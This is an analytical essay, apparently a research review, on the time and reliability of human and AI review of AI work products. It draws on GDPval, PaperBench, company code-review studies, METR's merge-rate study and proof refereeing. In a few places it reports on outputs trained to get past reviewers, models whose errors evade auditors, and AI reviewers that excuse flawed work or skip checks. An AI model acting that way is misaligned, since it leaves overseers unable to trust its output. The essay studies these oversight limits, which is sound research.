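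Measurements of checking time have to include preparation. If someone spends 40 hours writing tests, that adds 12 minutes per output when the tests are used on 200 outputs, and the full 40 hours when they suit only one.

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that checking a solution is not generally easier than finding one. He suggested that the belief that it is easier comes from NP, a class of problems defined, roughly, as those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Since these problems are defined by being easy to check, they don't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one takes seconds, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

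The counterexample proves that the rule does not always hold, but is little evidence of how often it fails in ordinary work. It also applies only if the reviewer must be able to check any program. Someone who wants a program that stops can ask for one that obviously does, or for one with a proof that it stops, and reject everything else. So the effort of checking depends partly on what the producer must provide. Such requirements help when the producer is cooperative, but less so if training rewards outputs for getting past reviewers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

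Wei and Wentworth agree that both kinds of task exist, and they differ mainly over which kind people should have in mind. In the website example, the time and expertise needed depend heavily on what the reviewer has to establish. A visitor can confirm in minutes that the pages load, but a security expert could need weeks to confirm that the site never leaks a password, and might still be wrong. Checking that an output is safe is usually what matters for oversight, rather than checking that it works.

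### Timing people who solve and grade

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, compared solving problems with grading solutions. They gave primary-school maths problems to 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. Each person solved three problems and graded solutions to nine others. Three of those solutions were sound, three had a wrong answer, and three had the right answer but flawed reasoning, such as a missing step or scrambled steps. Half the participants solved first and half graded first.

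People solved 80.8% of the problems. They gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions, and marked down 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with flawed reasoning. Grading took significantly less time than solving for all three kinds of solution. This seems to support Wei, because people graded about as accurately as they solved, and faster.

The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because guessing helps graders much more than it helps solvers. Graders marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions. If they guessed whenever they didn't know whether a solution was sound, some of the flawed ones they caught must also have been lucky guesses. Subtracting 16.9 percentage points from the share they caught suggests they recognised about 63% of the wrong answers and 58% of the flawed arguments without guessing. By this estimate, people graded faster than they solved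 but less reliably. Sun and colleagues let participants choose their own pace, so the experiment doesn't show whether graders would still have been faster if they had taken enough time to be right as often as solvers.

Graders spent the least time on sound solutions. These solutions were a few lines long, and a grader who had followed every line had nothing left to check. Checking longer work rarely has such a clear end, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier argument that accepting correct work takes longer than catching an error.

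Nine AI models did the same tasks on a larger set that also included harder problems. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. But GPT-5 gave full marks to 48% of the solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, and even the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so for 17%. The models also used more words of reasoning to grade these solutions than to solve the problems. They often worked out the answer themselves, saw that it matched and then excused the faulty steps. In four models whose internals could be inspected, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal traces of the right answer with those of a wrong one, and more than half of the mistaken verdicts flipped.

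The result depends partly on what counts as acceptable. A customer who only wants the answer has no reason to reject a correct one because its steps are in the wrong order. But the result is a reason not to predict an AI's skill at reviewing a task from its skill at doing it, particularly when nobody has the right answer for comparison.

The experiment provides much less evidence about long work. Its participants typically spent 38 minutes on all twelve items, or about three minutes each, and everything they needed was on the page. Most of them could have solved the problems they were grading, so the experiment can't show whether people can check work that they couldn't do themselves.

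Suppose that checking a three-minute problem takes half as long as solving it. A 40-hour task is 800 times as long, so if checking time grows in proportion to task length, checking it takes 20 hours. If checking time grows with the square root of task length, it takes 42 minutes. If it grows with task length to the power 1.1, it takes 39 hours, about as long as doing the work again. Results from a study of three-minute problems fit all three growth rates equally well.

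To find how checking time relates to task length, researchers have to time both doing and checking the same tasks across a wide range of lengths, as OpenAI's GDPval has done for professional work that takes hours. They also have to hold the reliability of the checking fixed, because a quick check can miss most errors. Peer reviewers spend a few hours on papers that took months to write, but in the *BMJ* trial they missed about 70% of the major errors.

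## Expert review of AI work products, 2025 to 2026

GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, such as preparing a revenue forecast or an engineering drawing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts need an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 published tasks and 109 minutes to assess an AI model's version.

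The figure of 404 minutes to complete a task comes from the people who wrote the tasks, who reported how long each one takes in practice. Others in the same occupation checked and corrected their figures. The figure of 109 minutes for grading comes from software that logged how long graders took, counting only the first time each person graded a task. Patwardhan and colleagues publish only the average grading time. Because the tasks take from half an hour to 100 hours, grading times for individual tasks could show how checking time grows with task length.

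### The limit on time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues use the two times to estimate how much faster an expert could work with AI. The expert asks a model for the deliverable, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. On average this takes

$$M + V + (1-w)H,$$

where $M$ is the time the model needs, $V$ is the review time, $H$ is the time to do the task by hand and $w$ is the chance that the model's version is good enough.

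GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to complete a task, and graders preferred its version to a human expert's 39% of the time. An expert needs 109 minutes to review the output and 404 minutes to do the task by hand. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the work by hand the other 61% of the time, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the expected total is (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. Without any reviewing or redoing, GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast.

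Trying a model saves time only when $w$ is greater than $(M+V)/H$, which is 28% for a model as fast as GPT-5. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so an expert who kept asking it for new versions would take more than twice as long as one who never used it.

Even if every version were good enough, the expert would still wait 4.5 minutes for the model and review for 109 minutes. Lijo points out that the work could then go at most 404/113.5, or about 3.6, times as fast. A model that answered instantly would raise this limit only to 3.7.

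Later models have moved towards the limit. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 70.9%. This probably includes ties, since Epoch AI says the public leaderboard reports wins plus ties as well as wins alone. If generation and review take as long as before, and a tie is good enough, an expert who keeps asking for new versions would work 2.5 times as fast. The formula is harder to apply to the newest models. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks them by Elo score, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, which doesn't give the share of outputs an expert would accept.

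The limit holds only if someone reviews every output and review gets no faster. An organisation could exceed it by checking only a sample, or by making outputs quicker to check.

### How far to trust the two times

The time to do a task by hand is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues give two means for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes and 569 minutes (9.49 hours), without explaining the difference. With 569 minutes, the limit would be 5.0.

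Newer completion times for these tasks point the opposite way. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for experts working without AI, less than half of GDPval's median of 5 hours. If the average fell in the same proportion, it would be about 189 minutes and the limit would be 1.7. Trying GPT-5 once would then take longer than doing the task by hand, unless experts who work that fast also review faster.

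Grading is a rough substitute for reviewing. GDPval's graders ranked two or more deliverables and explained their choices, which probably takes longer than reading one. But they only had to decide which was better, and an expert signing off on a deliverable may need much longer to make sure it has no serious errors. Graders were also new to the task, while a manager who assigned it would already know what it involved.

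The formula assumes that the expert redoes a rejected deliverable from scratch. Other experts rated about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as acceptable but worse than the human version. If only the bad and catastrophic ones need redoing, one try with GPT-5 makes the work about 2.2 times as fast.

Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but two graders of the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, graders err independently, and ties are ignored, 71% agreement implies that each grader is right about 82% of the time. An expert that accurate would accept 43% of GPT-5's deliverables, and about a quarter of those should have failed. Because this expert accepts more deliverables than an error-free reviewer would, the work would seem to go 1.5 times as fast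 instead of 1.39 times. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, so real reviewers may be more accurate than this, but reviewers who miss flaws make AI seem to save more time than it does.

Zeinali and colleagues estimate the time saved more directly, because they also have times for experts who used Claude models. These times include prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time. This makes them 1.3 times as fast, which is within GDPval's range for GPT-5. The margin of error is wide, from 5% more time to 46% less, and different people worked with and without AI.

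The data set also splits the time experts spent working without AI into reading the request, using source files, doing the work and checking it, but the paper doesn't report an average for each part. Calculating these averages would show how long experts spend checking their own work, which may be quicker than checking an AI's because they already know how they did it.

### Grading attempts to replicate research

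Review can take much longer than GDPval's 109 minutes. In PaperBench, another OpenAI test, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers, writing all the code themselves. Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, although the paper's cost estimate assumes 12 (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). People who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs spent 48 hours on each of three papers, and the best attempts met an average of 41% of the weighted requirements. So grading may take from a quarter to most of the time a person spends on an attempt.

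To make grading manageable, Starace and colleagues split the 20 replications into 8,316 yes-or-no requirements, each small enough that they thought an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. Each replication has between 69 and 1,963 requirements, which would take 17 to 491 hours to check at 15 minutes each. The average is 416, and a 12-hour review of that many allows less than two minutes for each, so either most requirements are very quick to check or graders don't look at them closely.

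Each list also took many tens of hours to write, with help from one of the paper's authors, but a benchmark can reuse the list for every model that attempts the paper.

An AI judge graded attempts for about $66 each, compared with $1,200 for an expert at $100 an hour, and agreed with experts on 83% of requirements. It did best at judging whether the results matched the paper's and worst at judging whether code was correct. Starace and colleagues treat the experts' grades as the right answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the experts were wrong.

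### How long to keep checking

GDPval's formula takes the review time as given. Lijo instead works out how long a reviewer should check, using Koopman's theory of search.

Suppose a share $q$ of drafts contain one error that matters, and the reviewer finds errors according to the exponential detection curve, with a mean time of $k$ minutes. An error takes $R$ minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs $c$ minutes of somebody's time later if it escapes. After $t$ minutes of checking, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is $qe^{-t/k}$. One more minute has a $1/k$ chance of turning up such an error, which would save $c - R$ minutes. The minute is worth spending as long as

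$$q e^{-t/k} \times \frac{c-R}{k} > 1.$$

The chance of a hidden error keeps falling as the reviewer looks, and further checking stops being worthwhile when it reaches

$$q^* = \frac{k}{c-R}.$$

Getting there takes $k \ln(q/q^*)$ minutes. If $q$ is below $q^*$ to begin with, the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, $k$ is 5 minutes, $R$ is 10 minutes, and $c$, the time lost to an escaped error, is 600 minutes (ten hours). The threshold $q^*$ is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

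| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 5 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors are left in the draft after review. The reviewer always stops checking at the same level of remaining risk, and a better model only lets them reach it sooner. Greater accuracy reduces the number of errors left only once the model is so good that nobody should check its work.

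Making errors easier to find, by contrast, reduces the number that escape. If an AI cites the exact source of every figure and this halves $k$ to 2.5 minutes, only about 4 errors per 1,000 drafts escape. When 20% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time also falls from 15.8 minutes to 9.6.

The calculation counts the full loss from an escaped error, but that loss may fall on someone other than the reviewer. A reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss in the example, or 60 minutes, has a threshold of 10%. If one draft in ten is wrong, that reviewer's best choice is to check nothing.

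### When checking can stop

An organisation can stop checking once it knows that $q$ is below the threshold. In Lijo's example, establishing this with 95% confidence would take 352 audits without an error, by the same reasoning that gives about 300 tests for 99% reliability.

A model with a true error rate of 0.8%, just under the threshold, would probably fail, because its chance of 352 clean audits in a row would be only 6%. To have an even chance of passing, a model would need an error rate of about 0.2%.

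The audits also have to be thorough. With $k$ at 5 minutes, an audit that catches 99% of errors takes 23 minutes, so 352 of them take about 135 hours. If reviewers currently spend 4.3 minutes on each draft, the best time at a 2% error rate, they would have to skip checks on about 1,900 more drafts to save that many hours. By then the organisation may well have switched to a newer model and have to repeat the audits.

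If an undetected error wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 0.008% and the number of clean audits required rises to about 36,000. In practice, someone would have to keep checking work with stakes that high. In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, which would be nearly 2% of everything it produced.

### The cost of too much trust

The best checking time depends on what the reviewer believes about the model. Suppose a reviewer thinks it makes a tenth as many errors as it really does. In Lijo's example, this reviewer stops 11.5 minutes too early, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The extra errors cost an average of 45 minutes per draft. After subtracting the 11.5 minutes saved, the loss is about 33 minutes. (This applies when more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error. At lower rates this reviewer doesn't check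 at all, and the loss is smaller.)

Timing only the reviewers would make the trusting one look more productive. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because a reviewer who thinks the model makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

To test the effect of false beliefs about the error rate, Lijo had the AI reviewer from the lookup experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check 40 briefs, 12 of which had a wrong figure. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of checking and each missed error as 600 minutes of damage. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed a wrong figure in 9 (22.5%). This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of damage per brief.

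A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped very little, and a wrong figure still went uncaught in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the AI noted that the 3% was unverified but checked nothing.

These results are about one AI model, not people. The reviewer's behavior was also sensible given what Lijo had told it. Checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, while skipping the check at a 3% error rate would have lost an average of only 18 minutes. People rarely have an explicit penalty for a missed error, and they may distrust a stated error rate or get bored and stop early.

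Lijo finds a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer would take less than about 48 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because they had little at stake. An experiment would have to vary the stakes or tell some participants how often GPT-4 was wrong to distinguish between these explanations.

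### Relaxing the assumptions

Some of Lijo's conclusions need only weak assumptions. If more checking time never lowers the chance of catching an error, a reviewer who trusts the model more will not check for longer or catch more errors. Even that assumption can fail. Recchia and colleagues found that searching can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

The prediction that the number of escaped errors stays the same is less robust. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts with an escaped error falls slightly, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts were wrong to begin with to 0.60% when 30% were. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment also didn't behave as predicted. In 96% of reviews it checked either every figure or none, rather than checking a little more as the stated error rate rose.

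A bigger problem is that $k$ may rise as models improve. If a better model mostly stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones take longer to find. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 2% while $k$ doubles from 5 minutes to 10. The threshold doubles to 1.7%, and the best checking time falls from 15.8 minutes to 1.7. Twice as many errors escape review, even though the model makes a tenth as many and the reviewer spends the best amount of time checking. The organisation is still better off, because the review time saved outweighs the harm from the extra missed errors.

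When some errors are easy to find and others are hard, the best checking time depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, and half of these errors take an average of 2 minutes to find and the other half 30 minutes. If $c$ is 600 minutes, the reviewer should stop after about 10 minutes, having caught nearly all the easy errors and few of the hard ones. If $c$ doubles to 1,200, the reviewer should stop after 41 minutes. With a single kind of error, doubling $c$ would add only about $k \ln 2$, or 3.5 minutes when $k$ is 5. An organisation with only a rough idea of how serious its errors are could therefore badly misjudge how long to review.

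The last case is a detection curve with a ceiling. Write $a$ for the share of errors the reviewer can find at all, since $c$ now stands for the cost of an escaped error. The same reasoning gives a best checking time of $k \ln(aq/q^*)$, and errors escape in a share

$$q^* + (1-a)q$$

of drafts. With $a$ = 0.8 and the other numbers from Lijo's example, errors escape in 4.8% of drafts when 20% were wrong to begin with, and in 1.2% when 2% were. A better model now does reduce escaped errors, because it makes fewer of the errors that the reviewer can't find.

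When 20% of drafts are wrong, the errors this reviewer can't find waste an average of 24 minutes per draft. That is more than the time spent checking, so a second reviewer with different expertise may be worth paying for. But the organisation might never notice the problem from its time records, because the limit on what the reviewer can find shortens the best checking time by only about a minute.

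The organisation might not notice from its audits either. If the auditors can find only 80% of errors, it needs 440 clean audits instead of 352, and it would have to know about this limit to ask for the extra 88. If the model comes to make only errors that the auditors can't find, every audit will be clean, however many drafts are wrong.

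## Reviewing AI-written code, 2025 to 2026

GDPval's estimate of the time AI can save assumes that an expert reviews every output, but many software companies no longer do this. Their developers use AI to write most of the code, and their review software logs who approved each change and when. Two large studies of such logs have results that seem to conflict. At one company, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes and commented on fewer of them, while across 655 firms, reviews took longer and drew more comments.

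### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, which somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month instead of 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

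The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The falling shares make it look as if people were reviewing less. Combined with the growth in volume, they imply that people reviewed more than before, but not nearly enough to keep up. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026:

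| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By April 2026, about as many pull requests went without any human review as the company had produced altogether in early 2025.

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, commented reviews per reviewer rose by only about a tenth, while approvals without comment nearly doubled. He and colleagues saw the same pattern in individuals, with the median reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for commented reviews, and the extra pull requests got a quick approval, a review by software or no review.

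It's hard to believe that these reviewers doubled their silent approvals and still read each change as carefully as before. But an approval without comment can follow a careful reading, and such approvals were already the norm at Google before AI.

AI may not be the only reason code review is changing. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in repositories without agents. Awan concludes that the change reflects a wider trend in software development. However, developers in the comparison group may have used AI in ways that left no trace in the repository, so the wider trend could itself be partly due to AI.

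The AI-written pull requests that people reviewed took longer. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, they waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. They drew 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, so these may have been harder in ways that the adjustment missed.

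The company's overall figures masked longer delays among pull requests with a written human comment. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volumes rose sharply, at least 114 hours at the peak, and still at least about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests together, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them were skipping human comment, so the fall did not show that reviewers had caught up.

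### Slower reviews at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that had not.

The August version of the paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. Agents increased pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

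A revision in November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main estimates:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
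| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Finished tasks rose by 13.7%, with borderline significance. The larger effects may come from better agents in the added months or from the different set of firms. The effect on speed may also have changed direction over time. When Jellyfish introduced a preliminary version of the research, it wrote that pull requests in its own data were moving through faster.

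The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, less than either waiting time or active review time. A total can't grow by a smaller percentage than both of its parts, so the three estimates probably cover slightly different sets of pull requests or define the intervals differently. They are good evidence of a large slowdown, but they aren't precise to a tenth of a percent.

### Why one company's reviews got thinner

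The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is the volume of pull requests. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data had about a third more pull requests to review and put about 43% more labour into reviewing them. The company that He and colleagues studied would have needed roughly three times the reviewing hours to give each pull request the same attention, but it had only 50% more reviewers. It also had a public target for merged pull requests, which reviewers help to meet when they approve them.

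In both studies, pull requests that people reviewed properly took longer, and at He and colleagues' company the AI-written ones also drew more comments. The studies' results differ because of the share of pull requests at that company that skipped human review. In Chen and Stratton's data, people still did most of the reviewing, even though 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools.

An average over 655 firms could also include some that stopped reading most of their code. Woodruff suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Plotting each firm's share of changes with a written human comment against its growth in volume would test whether volume is the explanation. If it is, firms whose output doubled or tripled should look like the one He and colleagues studied.

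Finished software has grown much less than code in other data too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose the two contribute equally to begin with. In the standard formula that economists use for such cases, output is then

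$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $A$ is AI effort and $H$ is human effort, both starting at 1. Tripling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by about 24%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The human effort here includes design, testing and coordination as well as review, so review is responsible for only part of this limit.

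### What timestamps miss

Neither study measured how long reviewers spent reading the code. The study by He and colleagues timed the interval from the first human review to the merge, during which the reviewer may have been away or the author may have been fixing something. Chen and Stratton's "active review" has the same weakness, because their records come from tools such as GitHub, the issue tracker Jira and Google Calendar, which log actions but not how long someone spends reading.

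In the November estimates, labour spent on review rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers spent about as much labour per line as before. If these rough estimates are right, most of the 58.5% increase in active review time was not extra reading. Pull requests could have stayed open longer because reviewers were handling more of them at once and code authors had more revisions to make.

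Comment counts can mislead in the same way. The estimates imply that comments per line rose by about 31%. If reviewers spent no more labour per line, this is more likely because there was more to criticise than because they read more closely. A reviewer who always catches half the errors will write 31% more comments when the code contains 31% more errors. Comments per line can therefore rise while reviewers catch the same share of errors and miss a larger number of them.

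Shorter review times would be just as ambiguous. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output grows by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Firms therefore have a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff points out that they can do this with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting more code through automatically, and that time to approval falls either way.

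Screen recordings come closer to measuring attention. METR used them in its 2025 trial of experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects with and without AI tools and took 19% longer with them. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code, or 11 minutes of a two-hour task. This figure includes only checking by the person who asked for the code, before any colleague saw it. It also dates from early 2025, when developers typically asked for much less code at a time.

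In METR's 2026 follow-up, developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no change. METR considered the results unreliable because many participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI does most of the writing, so leaving them out would distort a measurement of reviewing time as much as one of speed.

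### Fewer human reviews but no more reverts

Thinner review does not appear to have let more errors through. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After submitting an AI-written pull request, developers there were more likely than after other pull requests to submit a bug fix to the same repository within one or two weeks. But they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing AI code. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

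That is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that human review made no difference, because a useful safeguard can shrink without visibly affecting reverts. Suppose a human review with a written comment catches half of the serious errors and other reviews catch none. If the share of pull requests with comments falls from 39% to 21%, the share of serious errors that escape rises from 80.5% to 89.5%, a relative increase of only 11%. If AI-written changes contained a tenth fewer serious errors to begin with, the revert rate would stay about the same.

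The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch. Or the human reviews may never have caught many, as seems to have been the case at Google. These explanations have very different implications for a company deciding how much human review to keep. It could find out which applies by planting errors in code and sending some of the code to people, some to the AI reviewer and some to both.

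Counting reverts also misses damage that takes time to appear. A change is reverted only if somebody notices an error and decides that undoing the change is the best response, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. At this company, the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, less than six months before the data end.

### Tests as a cheap check

Running a test suite takes almost no human time, so a company could save most of its reviewing hours if passing the tests were enough to accept a change. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often AI-written changes that pass are good enough to merge. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change and,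 if not, gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that as the best score anyone could expect and divided the AI models' merge rates by it, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rates. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points.

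The two gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the AI-written changes passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction. So about 39% of the changes that passed the tests were acceptable before the correction, and about 58% after it.

The correction allows for maintainers wrongly rejecting changes, but not for wrongly accepting them. If they also accepted a tenth of the unacceptable changes that passed the tests, the true share of acceptable changes would be about 29% and the gap 28 points. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would make the gap 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since their own projects had merged them. But no plausible version of the correction eliminates the gap.

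It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer judged all of pytest's changes, so that figure may reflect a strict reviewer rather than the code.

Tests were much better at identifying bad changes than good ones. When METR had maintainers look at changes that had failed, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. A company can therefore reject failing changes with little risk of losing a valid one, which in this sample would have spared reviewers 42% of the work. Passing was much less informative. It raised the chance that a change was acceptable only from 33% to 58%, so reviewers would still have to read everything that passed.

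Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught them. Others worked but were badly written, and a company that only needs working code this month might accept those. Even so, the choice of standard greatly affects estimates of what AI can do. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval.

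The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may write code that maintainers like better. The AI models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's objections and try again. The changes were also small. The human versions altered an average of 17 lines, so reviewers could have kept the whole change in mind, which is impossible with much of what AI agents now submit.

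METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Comparing review time with writing time for the same people and the same code requires both numbers, but the published results include neither.

### The expensive minority

Some AI-written changes take far more reviewing effort than others, which an average review time does not show. Of 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents, 28.3% merged almost at once, while a minority took up much of the reviewers' effort. As an illustration, if the 28.3% took no reviewing time and the times for the rest were lognormally distributed with $\sigma = 1$, the most demanding fifth of all the pull requests would take about two thirds of the total time.

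When a change is merged almost instantly, either the person who merged it had checked it beforehand or nobody checked it, because nobody can read more than a few lines that quickly. Counting these merges as reviews that took a few seconds would make AI-written code look far easier to verify than it is.

The number of files in a pull request and the size of its patch (the lines it adds and removes) were good predictors of which pull requests would take a lot of effort to review. Both are known as soon as the agent submits its work. A larger patch gives the reviewer more to read, and more files can mean more parts of the program to understand. One person may know enough to review forty changed lines in one function, but forty lines spread over ten files can affect ten parts of a program, and the reviewer has to work out how those parts interact.

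These are still predictions about groups of changes. A reviewer can approve a renamed variable in minutes even if the change touches hundreds of files, while a one-line change to the code that checks passwords may deserve an afternoon of review. A company that used size alone to decide what to read would miss changes of the second kind.

The predictions are also limited by the measure of effort, which in data like these usually has to come from comments and other visible activity. Part of the relationship between size and measured effort then arises simply because a longer patch has more lines to comment on. Comments also have little to do with time. A reviewer can type "rename this" in five seconds, or spend an hour on the harder job of checking that a change is safe and leave no comment.

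Review bots also accounted for about half of all comment events at He and colleagues' company, so the researchers had to exclude those events to see what people were doing. Including them would have made reviewing effort appear to surge, even though people were commenting on a shrinking share of the code.

### Who can review the code

Companies mostly give reviews to people who already know the code. According to Woodruff, such people did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. This limits how fast a company can add reviewing capacity, since even a skilled new employee needs time to learn the code. When METR timed contractors who were new to its code, they were far slower than the maintainers at fixing issues.

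The 82.8% figure shows who does the reviewing, so it isn't evidence that familiar reviewers catch more errors. They might be faster because they know where to look or because they trust code that resembles what they have seen before. Firms could test this with their existing records by comparing reviews done while the usual reviewer was on holiday with reviews from ordinary weeks, and tracing later bugs back to both. This comparison would be fairer than most because holidays have little to do with how difficult the code is.

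AI may also reduce the number of people who know the code, because developers used to learn a program partly by writing it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of understanding.

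In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. An agent may repeat its own misunderstandings when it reviews, so its approval is weak evidence that the code is correct. 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

Some firms have instead raised the level of expertise they require of reviewers. One engineer among the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code. Whether the rule reduces outages probably depends on how well those engineers know the code.

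## Mathematical proofs: from years of refereeing to computer checking

A company can merge code that mostly works, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

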